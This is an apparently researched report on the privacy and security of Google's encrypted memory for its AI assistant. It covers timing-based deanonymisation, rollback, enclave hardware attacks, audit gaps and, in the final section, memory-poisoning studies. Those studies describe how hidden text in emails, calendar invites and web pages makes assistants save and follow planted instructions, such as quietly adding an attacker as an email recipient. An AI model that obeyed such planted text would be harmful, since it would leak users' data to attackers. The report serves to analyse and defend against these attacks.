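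Opal, the research design, also gives each user separate databases. Kaviani and colleagues don't try to hide who is connecting, because they reason that network traffic reveals this anyway. Google built its relay to hide who is connecting, so a visible database number would reduce the anonymity of Google's users.

Repeated timing can link a database number to a user, even though the number itself doesn't identify anyone. Suppose an observer knows when the server opens database 4417 and which devices contacted the service at about the same moment. Suppose also that the service has 10 million users, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of connecting in any given short window.

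- After one observation, about 10,000 users are candidates for the owner of database 4417.
- After two, only about 10 of them will have connected in both windows.
- After three, the expected number of other users left is 0.01, so about 99 times out of 100 only the owner remains.

In general, if each of *N* users has a chance *p* of connecting in each window, about *N* × *p*^*k* candidates remain after *k* observations. The observer can narrow the list this way because the stable number links the observations. Without it, the observer would have three separate lists of 10,000 people and no reason to compare them.

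The example assumes that the observer can see the number, has a complete list of devices for each window, and is watching people who connect independently. But people have similar habits, and many may check their calendars before work. If that gives everyone who matched once a 1 in 10 chance of matching each time after that, the observer needs seven observations instead of three to be equally certain.

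Stored tokens would slow the observer down further. If a phone can collect a token in the morning and use it at any time that day, the observer can learn from the token server's records only who might have connected that day. If each user collects a token on half of all days, the observer needs about 24 days of activity before fewer than one other candidate remains on average. Someone who uses an assistant every day would provide that in less than a month.

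Google runs both the token server and the storage, so it could have records from both. In 2025, when there was no database to watch, NCC Group already considered timing the most prominent privacy risk. Google could reduce the risk by not keeping detailed records from either, but users would have to trust it to do so.

### What the storage system can learn

An enclave on a server has to fetch encrypted records through software that the provider controls, so the provider can log every read without attacking the enclave. When an assistant searches a database on a phone instead, no outside company can watch which records it reads.

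Kaviani and colleagues write that knowing which records a system retrieves is nearly as revealing as reading the question, because the records resemble the question in meaning. Suppose the enclave writes a group of records during a clinic's opening hours. Three weeks later, it reads the same group every morning. Someone who can observe this activity in the storage system and knows about the clinic can guess that the user is asking about a treatment.

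The size of encrypted data can also reveal information. NCC Group found that the 2025 system did not pad its messages, so anyone who could see an encrypted message could work out the length of the original. Zhou and colleagues, who designed MemTrust, warn that the sizes of stored files and the frequency of access can also leak information about what a user is doing.

The strongest defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), a way of arranging data so that a program's requests don't reveal to the storage system which record it is accessing. Opal uses a version that arranges encrypted blocks in a tree. Suppose the tree has eight branches, and a note about the bookcase's side panel belongs to branch 3. The enclave records the note's branch in a private list.

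1. To read the note, the enclave fetches one block from each level of the tree on the way to branch 3. One of the blocks is the note, and the others are there for disguise.
2. The enclave assigns the note to a new branch at random, say 6.
3. It later encrypts the note again and writes it back somewhere along the way to branch 6.

If the woman asks about the panel again, the storage system receives a read towards branch 6. It would receive the same kind of read if she asked about her diabetes.

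The number of reads also has to stay the same, because a question that needs 30 records would otherwise look different from one that needs three. This is difficult for an AI memory because it often searches by following one clue to the next. Opal follows the clues inside the enclave, using its small index of people, dates and projects. It then makes two fixed-size fetches, one for the lists of numbers that represent meaning and one for the text.

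Opal saves a new memory in 0.94 seconds. Kaviani and colleagues report that it saves memories about nine times as fast as a protected design based on earlier work and answers questions about three times as fast, with infrastructure that costs one fifteenth as much. Both systems are protected, so Google can't use this comparison to work out how much time and money protection adds over having none.

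Opal still reveals whether the user is searching or saving, and when. An hour of steady saving on a Tuesday morning might suggest a recorded meeting. Opal's security proof assumes that nobody has broken into the enclave.

In principle, ORAM could also solve the problem of database 4417. Google could hide whose records the storage system is fetching by putting everyone's records into one shared tree. The tree gets one level deeper each time the number of records doubles, so going from one user with 100,000 records to 10 million such users would add only about 23 levels. But the enclaves would have to keep track of a trillion records and coordinate reads for everyone at once, which is probably much harder than fetching the extra blocks.

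### Cheaper disguises

Zhou and colleagues chose weaker but simpler protection for MemTrust, and built a prototype on AMD's SEV-SNP, the same enclave technology that Google uses for its ordinary processors. They report these defences and costs:

- **Decoy searches.** For each real search, the enclave also fetches groups of records that it doesn't need. With one decoy per search, the system does twice the computing and can answer half as many questions.
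- **Detours.** A search for related records sometimes takes a wrong turn on purpose. Together with fetching in fixed-size batches, this uses two to three times the memory bandwidth and reduces the number of searches accordingly.
- **A steady flow of changes.** The enclave saves new records at a fixed rate and invents fake ones when there is nothing to save. Zhou and colleagues give no separate cost.
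- **Hidden forgetting.** A background program rewrites the whole database, so an observer can't tell which records have expired. It takes about 12% of the processor's time.

The paper claims that MemTrust reduces performance by less than 20%. That figure cannot include the decoy searches, because they halve the number of answers.

Decoys also offer less protection when someone repeats a search, because the storage system can compare the lists of groups it was asked for. Suppose a database has 1,000 groups of records, and each search fetches the right group with four random decoys. If the woman asks about her treatment twice, the storage system gets two lists of five groups. The right group is on both lists, and the chance that any of the decoys is on both is less than 2%.

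Zhou and colleagues call the protection "best-effort" and say it works against an observer who sees only a snapshot. A cloud provider, however, can watch for years. The enclave could prevent this simple comparison by reusing the same decoys whenever it fetches a particular group, but the observer would still learn from the repeated set that the user had returned to a subject.

Some information can still leak even with all of MemTrust's defences. The timing of disk reads can reveal how much of the database is in active use, and someone who watches the network for long enough might learn to tell searches from maintenance.

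Pogorelec does not report whether Google uses ORAM, decoys or neither.

### Serving an old copy

A server can also cause harm by giving the enclave a genuine but outdated copy of the database. Suppose a patient tells her assistant on Monday that her doctor has replaced one drug with another. On Tuesday, the server presents Sunday's copy. The enclave decrypts it and finds no sign of tampering, because the copy was valid on Sunday. The assistant then answers her questions as if she were still taking the old drug.

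Restoring an old copy of the database, known as rollback, could bring back a memory that the user has deleted. If the system keeps its list of approved devices in the database, rollback could also readmit a stolen phone. Kaviani and colleagues note that enclaves have no built-in protection against rollback for data they store elsewhere.

MemTrust's defence is a tree of fingerprints. The enclave calculates a fingerprint for each block of data, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint represents the whole database. A change to any block changes the final fingerprint. For 100,000 blocks, the enclave has to recalculate about 17 fingerprints after each change.

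The final fingerprint must be stored where the server can't replace it, or the server could supply old data with its matching old fingerprint. To prevent this, MemTrust uses protected memory or a counter that can only go up. Zhou and colleagues found that checking the fingerprints and moving data in and out of the enclave reduced throughput by 15% to 20% when the system read scattered records, and by less than 8% when it read them in order.

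Opal relies on the request counter on the user's device, but a crash can still lose the latest changes. A dishonest provider could presumably cut the power on purpose, and the user might not be able to tell this from an accident. Pogorelec does not report how Google's design prevents rollback.

### Attacks on the enclave hardware

All of these defences depend on the enclave keeping its contents secret. In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In both, the attacker installs a small device between a server's memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage from such attacks, traces both to the same shortcut in how processors encrypt their working memory.

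If a processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an attacker who can't read the data can still recognise it when it reappears. A location that keeps switching between two encrypted patterns probably holds a yes-or-no value, and if a program is processing a key one digit at a time, the order of the patterns may reveal the key. TEE.fail exploits this by watching the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM instead makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

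The shortcut is built into the processor, so a software update can't remove it. An Intel enclave design for consumer processors resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, so a hardware solution is known.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Each processor uses this secret to make the keys that sign its attestation reports.

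| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Someone must install a low-cost device in the server | Servers with DDR4 memory | Secrets from the enclave's working memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Someone must install a device in the server | Servers with DDR5 memory, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP enclaves | On Intel, a key that certifies enclaves as genuine; on AMD, a way around a feature that hides encrypted memory |
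| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan processors | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

An attacker with the Milan secret should be able to forge a report saying that a server runs approved software. In Private AI Compute, Google's internal systems check AMD's reports and phones don't, so a forged report would have to pass those systems' checks. Neither Google's 2025 brief nor NCC Group names the generation of AMD processor in use, so it is unclear whether the attack applies to the service.

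*TEE Anchor* points out that attacks requiring a device are much harder to carry out in a guarded data centre. Google's brief says that physical security keeps attackers out of its data centres and that the servers are hardened against physical theft of data. These measures offer good protection against intruders, but weaker protection against Google itself.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, AMD's design assumes that whoever houses the server will not physically attack it. In the cloud, this is usually the same company that runs the software the enclave is supposed to be protected from. AMD has added defences against some attacks on memory, but users who don't trust Google to operate the server still have to trust it not to attack the hardware physically.

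The three attacks could expose a stored database even though none of them reads a disk directly. They reach data in use, or the keys used to attest that an enclave is genuine, and the database's key is itself data in use while the enclave is working.

Suppose an insider taps a server for an hour while 1,000 people use it. In 2025, the insider could have obtained at most their requests from that hour. If the server also handles database keys, the insider could collect up to 1,000 keys and use them on copies of the databases, which may go back years. People who did not connect during that hour would be safe. If each device sends a long-lived secret, as in Opal, the insider could also read later versions of each database until its user changed the secret.

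An enclave should hold a key for as short a time as possible, and the key should preferably open only the records the enclave needs. Giving each record its own key, as MemTrust does to make deletion easier, could also limit what an attacker gets, provided the enclave doesn't also receive the master key.

### A compromised phone

An attacker who has taken over a user's phone could obtain stored memories without attacking a server, because malicious software on the phone could request them just as the owner would. In 2025, such an attacker could reach what was on the phone and whatever the user sent during the attack. If memory were shared across devices, the attacker could also reach what the user had saved through their glasses and laptop.

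The frontend server checks the phone and the app, which may stop a phone with an obviously modified operating system, but not malicious software that the phone's own checks have missed. AISeal, the phone enclave that Ang and Jiang describe, would help here only if it also controlled who could use the cloud key.

Limiting requests could slow down a thief. Suppose the memory contains 100,000 pieces of text and each search returns ten. Copying everything would take at least 10,000 searches, or about six and a half hours at Opal's speed. If the service allowed only 200 searches a day, copying everything would take at least 50 days. The token server already limits how many tokens a device can request, so Google could enforce this limit there.

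But a single question about the user's bank, or about where she will be next week, could be enough for the thief, and no reasonable limit would prevent that. The assistant could require a fingerprint before revealing sensitive memories, but this would interrupt the user more often, and the assistant would also have to identify which memories were sensitive.

### What a court could demand

Governments can ask for stored data, and a service that stores nothing has little to give them. Zhou and colleagues mention the US CLOUD Act and China's Data Security Law among the reasons for not leaving readable memories with a provider. With the new memory, Google would have something to hand over:

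- the encrypted database, including any old copies in its backups
- the size of the database and the times when the server opened it, if Google keeps such records
- the token server's records of which devices contacted it and when, if Google keeps those
- a wrapped recovery key, if the system has one

A court that obtained the database could not read it without the user's key. Google already makes a similar claim about Android backups, whose keys are protected by its Cloud Key Vault service. In the service's documentation, Google says its servers cannot read or restore the backups' contents, and that only a device with the user's screen-lock code can decrypt them. If the assistant's memory had a recovery key of this kind, the database's security would depend on how strictly the service limited guesses at the code.

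The times and device records could still identify the owner of database 4417, by the method in the counting example. The relay company could supply network addresses if it also received a court order. NCC Group considered a court order the most likely way for Google and the relay company to end up working together. Google's stable database number would make their combined records more useful.

A court might also order Google to change the system. Courts in different countries may disagree about whether they can require this, but NCC Group explains how Google could comply. Borg Prime, the system that manages the programs on Google's servers, determines which servers count as genuine. Google could make it approve a modified frontend server that sends a copy of users' data elsewhere.

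In 2025, a modified server could have copied only the requests that people sent after the change. NCC Group added that the relay would still make it hard to single out one user. Neither limit would necessarily hold for a server with stored memories. The modified software could save only the key to one particular database when someone opened it. If a government order to modify the software took effect on Monday and the database's owner opened it on Tuesday, the government could read what she had told the assistant years earlier.

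NCC Group expected that Google's plans to let outsiders verify its server software would probably make such a change detectable. The risk of detection would deter Google from making the change secretly, but detection might come too late to protect the old memories.

Google could also make the change on the user's device, through an update to Android or the assistant's app that sends the key to Google. The servers would still be running exactly the software that the auditors had approved. If investigators have the user's phone and can unlock it, they may not need Google to change anything, because they can ask the assistant for the memories themselves.

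## Can outsiders check Google's claims?

Encryption protects a stored memory only if the enclave runs the software that Google says it runs. In 2025, users could not check the software, and outside experts could check it only with access that Google granted. Google promised more openness in September 2026, but press coverage does not make clear how much outsiders can now check without Google's help.

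### Why the checks ended at Google in 2025

NCC Group traced how a phone came to trust the frontend server. That trust depended mostly on two of Google's internal systems. Keystore holds encryption keys and uses them on behalf of other programs, and Borg Prime manages the programs on Google's servers.

1. The server produces a signed attestation report with a fingerprint of the software in its enclave.
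2. Borg Prime checks the report. If the enclave is genuine and the software is correct, Borg Prime gives the server a signed token that expires after a limited time.
3. The phone starts an encrypted session using a public key built into its software. Keystore has the matching private key.
4. The server presents its token, and Keystore uses the private key for it.
5. The phone can now complete the session, which it takes as proof that the server is genuine.

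This stops impostors, but it can't protect the user from Google. Similarly, a customer who calls the gas company to check an engineer's identity will catch a fraudster, but she still has to take the company's word for what the engineer has come to do.

Google writes the phone software that contains the public key. It runs Keystore and Borg Prime, and it decides which fingerprints Borg Prime accepts. It also runs the authority that gives each server the key for checking Borg Prime's tokens, and the clock that determines when the tokens expire. AMD makes the processor, but in the chain that NCC Group describes, only Google's systems check the processor's report. If Borg Prime approved a modified server, the phone would receive the same proof as it would for an unmodified one.

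A device can check more for itself. jer and extro (2026) describe in *confidential processing* how a journal app from their small company, sol pbc, checks the server before sending anything to the cloud. The app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a signed statement of what the server loaded when it started, and evidence from the AI chip, which it checks against keys from the chipmaker NVIDIA. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The values it accepts are part of its open-source release, so the company can't change them without visibly sending everyone a new version.

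Another Google product, the Confidential Space cloud service for sensitive workloads, works with an independent attestation service from Intel, according to a separate review by NCC Group. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system on Google's cloud in which at least two independent vendors supply the starting point for checks on sensitive components. Google therefore had alternatives to an entirely internal verification chain, at least for ordinary processors. NCC Group did see an advantage in Borg Prime, because Google already had security procedures built around it.

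### What the 2025 review covered

NCC Group assigned ten consultants to the review, who worked remotely for a total of 100 person-days:

- 21 days on the overall architecture
- 20 days on the Oak Session library and on attestation and encryption between the servers
- 44 days on the relay, the transparency log, the rules for outgoing connections and the frontend server's source code
- 15 days on writing and reviewing the public report

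The examination took 85 days, which is a serious effort but a small one for a system of this size. The consultants found the code complex and hard to navigate, and they could give the about 370 outgoing connections only what they called a "light-touch review".

NCC Group did not examine the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps that use the service. It therefore assumed that the enclave's isolation worked, and could not tell whether an app such as Recorder sends more data than it needs. It checked that the servers used Google's ALTS encryption correctly, but did not review how Google had built ALTS.

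NCC Group worked mostly from documents, source code and settings. To check that a crash would not save a copy of users' data, its reviewers watched over a shared screen while Google's staff crashed three programs. NCC Group recommended testing the running system to confirm that its protections worked as designed. The firm had relied mostly on that kind of test when it reviewed Confidential Space in the same year.

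Google wrote in its 2025 brief that an external auditor had validated "our system design". The phrase is accurate if read narrowly. The auditor found the design reasonable and parts of the code good, but did much less to test how the service worked in practice.

### The eleven findings

NCC Group rated three findings medium, four low and four informational, a rating for findings that pose no immediate threat. It rated none high or critical.

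| Rating | Finding | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | No limit on queued messages | An attacker sends messages until a program runs out of memory |
| Medium | No limit on attestation data | An attacker does the same before the encrypted session begins |
| Medium | Timing clues | Google or an insider matches a request to a phone |
| Low | Incorrect documentation for programmers | A function behaves in a way its user did not expect |
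| Low | Incomplete protocol transcript | An attacker may be able to interfere with the setup of a session |
| Low | Fragile checks on Android phones' keys | The server may accept a phone that it should reject |
| Low | Certificate quota | A malicious app uses up a phone's allowance and locks the owner out |
| Informational | Collusion between Google and the relay company | Together, the two companies identify who sent a request |
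| Informational | Manufacturers' certificates | Someone with a stolen certificate uses the service without limit, or Google blocks genuine phones in response |
| Informational | Keys stored on the phone | An owner extracts them and evades the limits on use |
| Informational | Error output after a crash | Developers could read user data if a program ever wrote it there |

The two medium findings about memory could interrupt the service but would not expose anyone's data. Google said it was working on both.

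The timing finding matters more for privacy. Google can't match a token to a phone, but it can compare when phones collect tokens with when requests arrive. If requests normally arrive one to two seconds after the phone collects its token, a request that arrives at 9:00:10 probably came from a phone that collected its token between 9:00:08 and 9:00:09. If 600 phones collect tokens each minute, about ten did so in that second. At three in the morning, when only six phones collect tokens each minute, the sender may have been the only phone to collect one in that second.

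The phone connects in four steps. Each step gives an earliest and a latest possible time for the request, which can shorten the list of candidates. A user's habits can shorten it further. NCC Group's examples are a user who often uploads large documents and one who always sends two requests at a time.

Google replied that having many simultaneous users already makes it hard to single out any one of them. NCC Group agreed that this helps, and understood that Google was also developing a mitigation. NCC Group considered an attack hard to carry out, but noted that a lone insider, the kind of attacker the design was mainly meant to protect against, could in principle try it with little chance of detection.

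The incomplete transcript affects the Oak Session library. Before two computers can encrypt their traffic, they must exchange messages that an attacker might alter. In a careful protocol, both sides calculate a fingerprint of the whole exchange and compare the results. If an attacker had deleted the strongest encryption method from one side's list of options, for example, the fingerprints would differ and the connection would fail.

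Oak Session did not record and verify the complete exchange. NCC Group could not determine whether an attacker could exploit this, and reported that Google was designing a fix.

The consultants also noticed a fragile function in the same library. It checks that each successful attestation result belongs to the current session, but if there are no successful results, it still reports success. NCC Group wrote that this should not happen in normal use and did not count it as a finding, but advised Google to make the function fail in that case.

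Google's published response does not address possible collusion between Google and the relay company. NCC Group pointed to two deterrents, the relay company's contract and the damage to both companies' reputations if anyone discovered the collusion.

### What "as a whole organization" means

NCC Group concluded that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose their data. To copy user data, someone would have to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. Google manages each under procedures meant to stop any one employee from subverting it.

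The first half of this conclusion depends partly on what Google told the consultants. On administrators' access, for instance, they wrote that they had limited knowledge of Google's internal security processes and relied on its staff for clarification. They found no sign of a weakness, but confirming that the controls were sufficient would have required much more work.

NCC Group considers it "logically unavoidable" that Google has the power to copy the data, because a practical AI model has to process readable data and Google builds the chips that process it.

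That argument is convincing for the chips but weaker for Borg Prime. Google would have to design, manufacture and install altered chips across its data centres to copy data through them, whereas it would only have to approve a modified program to copy data through Borg Prime. If phones checked the processor's signature and compared the server's software with a public record, Google would find it much harder to copy data secretly through Borg Prime, even though it would still make the chips.

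NCC Group wrote that it knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt. But the same document includes Google's plan to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### Fingerprints, programs and public logs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Google can add the fingerprint of each new version of its server software to the log before using that version. The log combines the entries' fingerprints into one fingerprint for the whole list, using the same kind of tree as MemTrust.

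Suppose the log has eight entries, and a phone needs to check that it contains the third. The operator sends the phone three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 combined, and one for entries 5 to 8 combined. The phone combines these with entry 3 and compares the result with the published fingerprint for the whole log. For a log with a million entries, the phone would need only about 20 fingerprints.

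A similar calculation can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. It would fail if Google had removed an entry. Google could still show one user a different log than it shows everyone else, so outsiders also have to compare the final fingerprints they receive.

Google already runs a log for the software on its Pixel phones. The *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains how an owner can extract an app from the phone and use a tool to check whether the log includes it. Outsiders can't extract software from a Google data centre, so they also need attestation evidence to find out what a server is running. A log can keep a phone from using unlisted server software only if the phone refuses to connect to servers running it.

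Even a perfect log may contain only fingerprints of programs. Google makes these fingerprints with SHA-256, a common method that turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the fingerprint from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Anyone who has a program can calculate its fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the program from the fingerprint alone.

| What Google publishes | What an outsider with attestation evidence can find out |
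|---|---|
| The fingerprint | Whether a server is running the listed version, and when the version changes |
| The finished program | What the program does, after slow and specialised work |
| The source code and exact build instructions | What the program does, and whether the published code produces the listed fingerprint |

In 2025, Google published fingerprints of its server programs before the programs handled any traffic. Users could also see in their Pixel's network log when the phone had contacted Private AI Compute. But verifying the server software required access to Google's internal systems. NCC Group concluded that only Google and auditors it had admitted could check whether someone had compromised the service.

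The procedure for those auditors was still in development and had several gaps:

- The instructions did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones, so a program signed with an attacker's key could have passed.
- One tool repeated whatever text a user entered, and the consultants used this to make a fake program appear valid. Google later said it had fixed the tool.
- Some programs may have relied on settings files that the log did not track. A change to such a file could alter how an approved program behaves.

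Google has made some other parts of its business easier for outsiders to check. According to its 2025 brief, the enclaves that calculate anonymous usage statistics run open-source software, and outsiders can verify their privacy properties.

Publishing the code does not guarantee that anyone will find the flaws in it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines several smaller companies that run AI models in enclaves and publish much of their software. One of them, NEAR AI, was attacked in November 2026. The app company teemoon had reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software and noticed as early as August that some control functions required no password. But teemoon missed the two flaws that the attacker used to run malicious code. At another company, Venice, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness that could let someone in control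 of its servers read the model's answers.

Miller counts only one professional audit of the enclave software that these companies share. In 2025, by contrast, Google had paid for a professional review but gave volunteers little to examine.

Outsiders also need to keep checking after a review ends. Miller reports that at a third company, Phala, an attacker breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed its protection. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* checks attestation evidence every day, but only from providers that expose it. Google had not opened its own evidence to outside inspection when it launched Private AI Compute.

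### What changed in September 2026

Pogorelec reports that Google published a "tamper-proof public record" of its server software. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since such a record lets others detect changes but can't prevent them. More importantly, Pogorelec does not report whether Google publishes the programs or only their fingerprints. It is also unclear whether outsiders can compare the record with the running servers without access to Google's internal systems.

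The second change is that users' devices "will be able to verify" that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. The future tense suggests a planned feature, but the description would also fit the old arrangement. Google had already promised in its 2025 brief that phones would confirm that a server was "genuine, unmodified" before exchanging data, which they did through Keystore and Borg Prime.

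The new check is a substantial improvement if the phone itself verifies the processor's signature and rejects any server whose software is missing from the public record. A modified server approved by Borg Prime would then either fail the check or leave an entry in that record for outsiders to find. If the phone still relies only on a key that Google's systems control, the new check changes little.

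Google also published the results of an independent audit. Pogorelec does not name the auditor or say which parts of the system it examined, so it is unclear whether the audit covered the persistent memory layer.

Outsiders can't use NCC Group's 2025 report to check Google's claims about the memory layer, because the consultants reviewed a system that never wrote user data to disk. An audit of the memory layer would have to answer new questions, such as whether the enclave erases the database key and whether it would accept an old copy of the database. If the consultants did look at the memory layer, they may have had only a design or a test version, because no announced product used it.

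Google also invited outside researchers to examine its security proofs. A proof can show that a design has a particular property under stated assumptions, but researchers would still have to check that the software follows the design and that the assumptions hold in Google's data centres.

### Have the promised inspection and bug bounty arrived?

At the launch in 2025, Google said that future releases would let experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. They could then confirm that the evidence included only programs that Google had approved for Private AI Compute and that third parties could inspect. The public record could be part of this, but it is unclear from the available reports whether experts can inspect the evidence yet. Google also promised further audits and wider access to its code and programs. An audit has followed, but it is unclear how much new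 access Google has given, if any.

Google's third promise was to expand its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, "to specifically include Private AI Compute". The program's general rules, published before the launch, already covered most content on domains such as google.com and deepmind.com, so researchers may have been able to report some flaws in the service from the start. With a specific category, they would know which attacks on the enclaves qualify and how much Google would pay.

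It is not clear that Google has created the bug bounty program it promised. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes a program for Google's AI products, but it dates from October 2025, before that promise. Sugue (2026), in *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000*, reports a much larger reward from November 2026, but for taking full control of other customers' Google Cloud projects.

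Uko (2026), in *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, reports that Google has stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty until 2027, after a flood of invalid AI-generated submissions. Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that did not exist, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. The Oak Session library is open source, but it is unclear whether the pause affects it.

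A bounty can lead researchers to flaws in this kind of system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how one of the security company's researchers received $150,000 for finding a path traversal in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's counterpart to Google's service. This flaw lets an attacker use a specially written file path to reach files outside the intended folder. Researchers would have a much harder time finding a similar flaw in Private AI Compute if they had only the fingerprints of its programs.

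## What can go wrong if nobody but the user can read the memory?

Even if the enclave runs the software Google says it runs, and nobody but the user can open her database, the database could still contain something false. Encryption controls who can read a memory, and related checks can reveal whether someone altered it in storage. But if the assistant saved a false statement to begin with, these measures protect that too.

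Some false memories are accidents, such as a dose that the Recorder app transcribed incorrectly. Others come from memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an assistant to save false or malicious content that affects later sessions. The attacker doesn't need the user's key or a hacked phone. The assistant reads the attacker's text in an email or on a web page, and the enclave then encrypts it with the user's own key and stores it in the database.

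### From one bad session to many

Attackers could already mislead assistants that had no memory. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on the publicly available Gemini assistant. The researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini followed the instructions, which led to spam, phishing and offensive content. The simplest version of the attack affected a single session, and a stateless system would have discarded the instructions when that session ended.

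If an assistant has a memory, an attacker can plant false information long before it causes harm. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. Suppose the assistant saves that address. Weeks later, the user asks it to send the colleague a contract, and it sends the contract to the attacker. For this to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it at the right moment and act on it.

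In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each of these steps on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They hid reusable attack text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, then had the assistant process them. In 500 tests, the planted memory was meant to change what the assistant said, for example by claiming the user preferred a certain brand. In another 200, it was meant to change what the assistant did, such as where it uploaded files.

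Gemini saved the planted memory in 88.6% of the first group and 67% of the second. The researchers then started new conversations without the original document. If the new task was related to a planted memory about actions, the system retrieved the memory in 95% of tests, and Gemini acted on the retrieved memory in 89%. Multiplying 67%, 95% and 89% gives a rough estimate of 57% for the overall success rate, because the researchers tested saving separately from the later steps. If the task was unrelated, the system retrieved the memory in 13% of tests.

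The researchers also tried a small set of their successful attacks on live services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers reported no live tests on Gemini.

The weakness affects more than one memory design. Torres and colleagues sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems, each running on four models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The systems saved about 98% of the malicious content, and about 60% of the attacks changed what the assistant later did.

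Both studies used small memories, whereas Google's could grow for years. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one poisoned item in an assistant's first session, then let the assistant continue with ordinary tasks. Depending on the memory system, the assistant did what the attacker wanted at least once in 15% to 46% of runs. Tuning the attack to each system raised the range to 30% to 71%.

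The researchers then filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack. The planted item affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system, because it competed with so many other memories. But in the worst-affected system, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

### Defences that work until the attacker is polite

The simplest defence is to instruct the assistant not to create memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain instruction, one that software had refined against attacks, and a plain instruction combined with markers around untrusted text. They also let the attacker adapt to each defence. The table shows how often each model saved a memory meant to change what it said. The first column of figures is for the original attack, and the others are for the adapted one.

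| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | Plain instruction and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 93.2% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 90.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 22–25% | 56.4% |

The result for Gemini is encouraging because it suggests that Google could block this particular attack with an instruction of a sentence or two. But the effect of the same instruction varies so much between models that it would be unwise to rely on this defense against other attacks or in later versions of Gemini.

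A filter that looks for suspicious text can miss malicious text that doesn't give orders. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for hidden instructions in their malicious emails, it detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

They also built a defence that scores each candidate memory before saving it. In its middle setting, a language model judges the memory's type and origin, and the software calculates a risk of *t* × (1 − *o*). The type score, *t*, is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact details. The origin score, *o*, is 0.2 for an email from an untrusted sender. The software rejects anything with a risk of 0.6 or more, and anything that doesn't seem useful.

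- "Copy this address on every client email" is an instruction, so its risk is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8. The software rejects it.
- "Your colleague's address has changed" is contact information, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An address is useful, so the software saves it.

The false address would do just as much harm. In the experiments, this setting let through most malicious memories. The strictest setting checks whether a memory could change the assistant's behaviour, uses a second model to check whether the attacker has manipulated the first, and screens memories again when the assistant retrieves them. This reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% on average for three of the models, including Gemini, and to 20% for a small Llama model. The assistants lost little usefulness. However, the experiments did not include attackers who knew about the defence.

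Screening memories as they are saved also misses attacks split across several records. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such defences weaken sharply against anything subtler than a direct falsehood. For instance, two records may each look harmless but mislead the assistant only when it retrieves them together.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a defence that lets the assistant remember a claim from outside but doesn't let the claim authorise any action. This defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack. In one test without it, a planted rule made the assistant add a hidden outside recipient to an email. The email also reached the right person, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. If Google's enclave recorded where each memory came from, it could apply a similar rule and ask the user before acting on anything from a stranger.

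Google could also lower the risk of poisoning by saving and retrieving less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that eager saving and retrieval make an assistant easier to poison but better at long tasks. Google wants a richer memory than a short list of facts, so it has a reason to accept the higher risk.

### One bad entry on every device

A planted entry in a shared memory would reach all of the user's devices, whereas it would stay on one device if each kept its own memory. Suppose a woman opens a web page on her laptop that contains hidden text saying she wants her receipts sent to a certain address. The next day, she asks her glasses to file a receipt. The glasses never opened the page, but the assistant finds the instruction in her database, with no obvious sign that it is false.

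None of these studies tested several devices. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who had an assistant switch between office work, travel, banking and workplace chat using a single memory. In four of the five memory systems, the planted item affected tasks outside the area it targeted, though less often than tasks within it. This suggests that a false memory about email would rarely interfere with the bookcase instructions, but could affect the woman's email on any device she sends it from.

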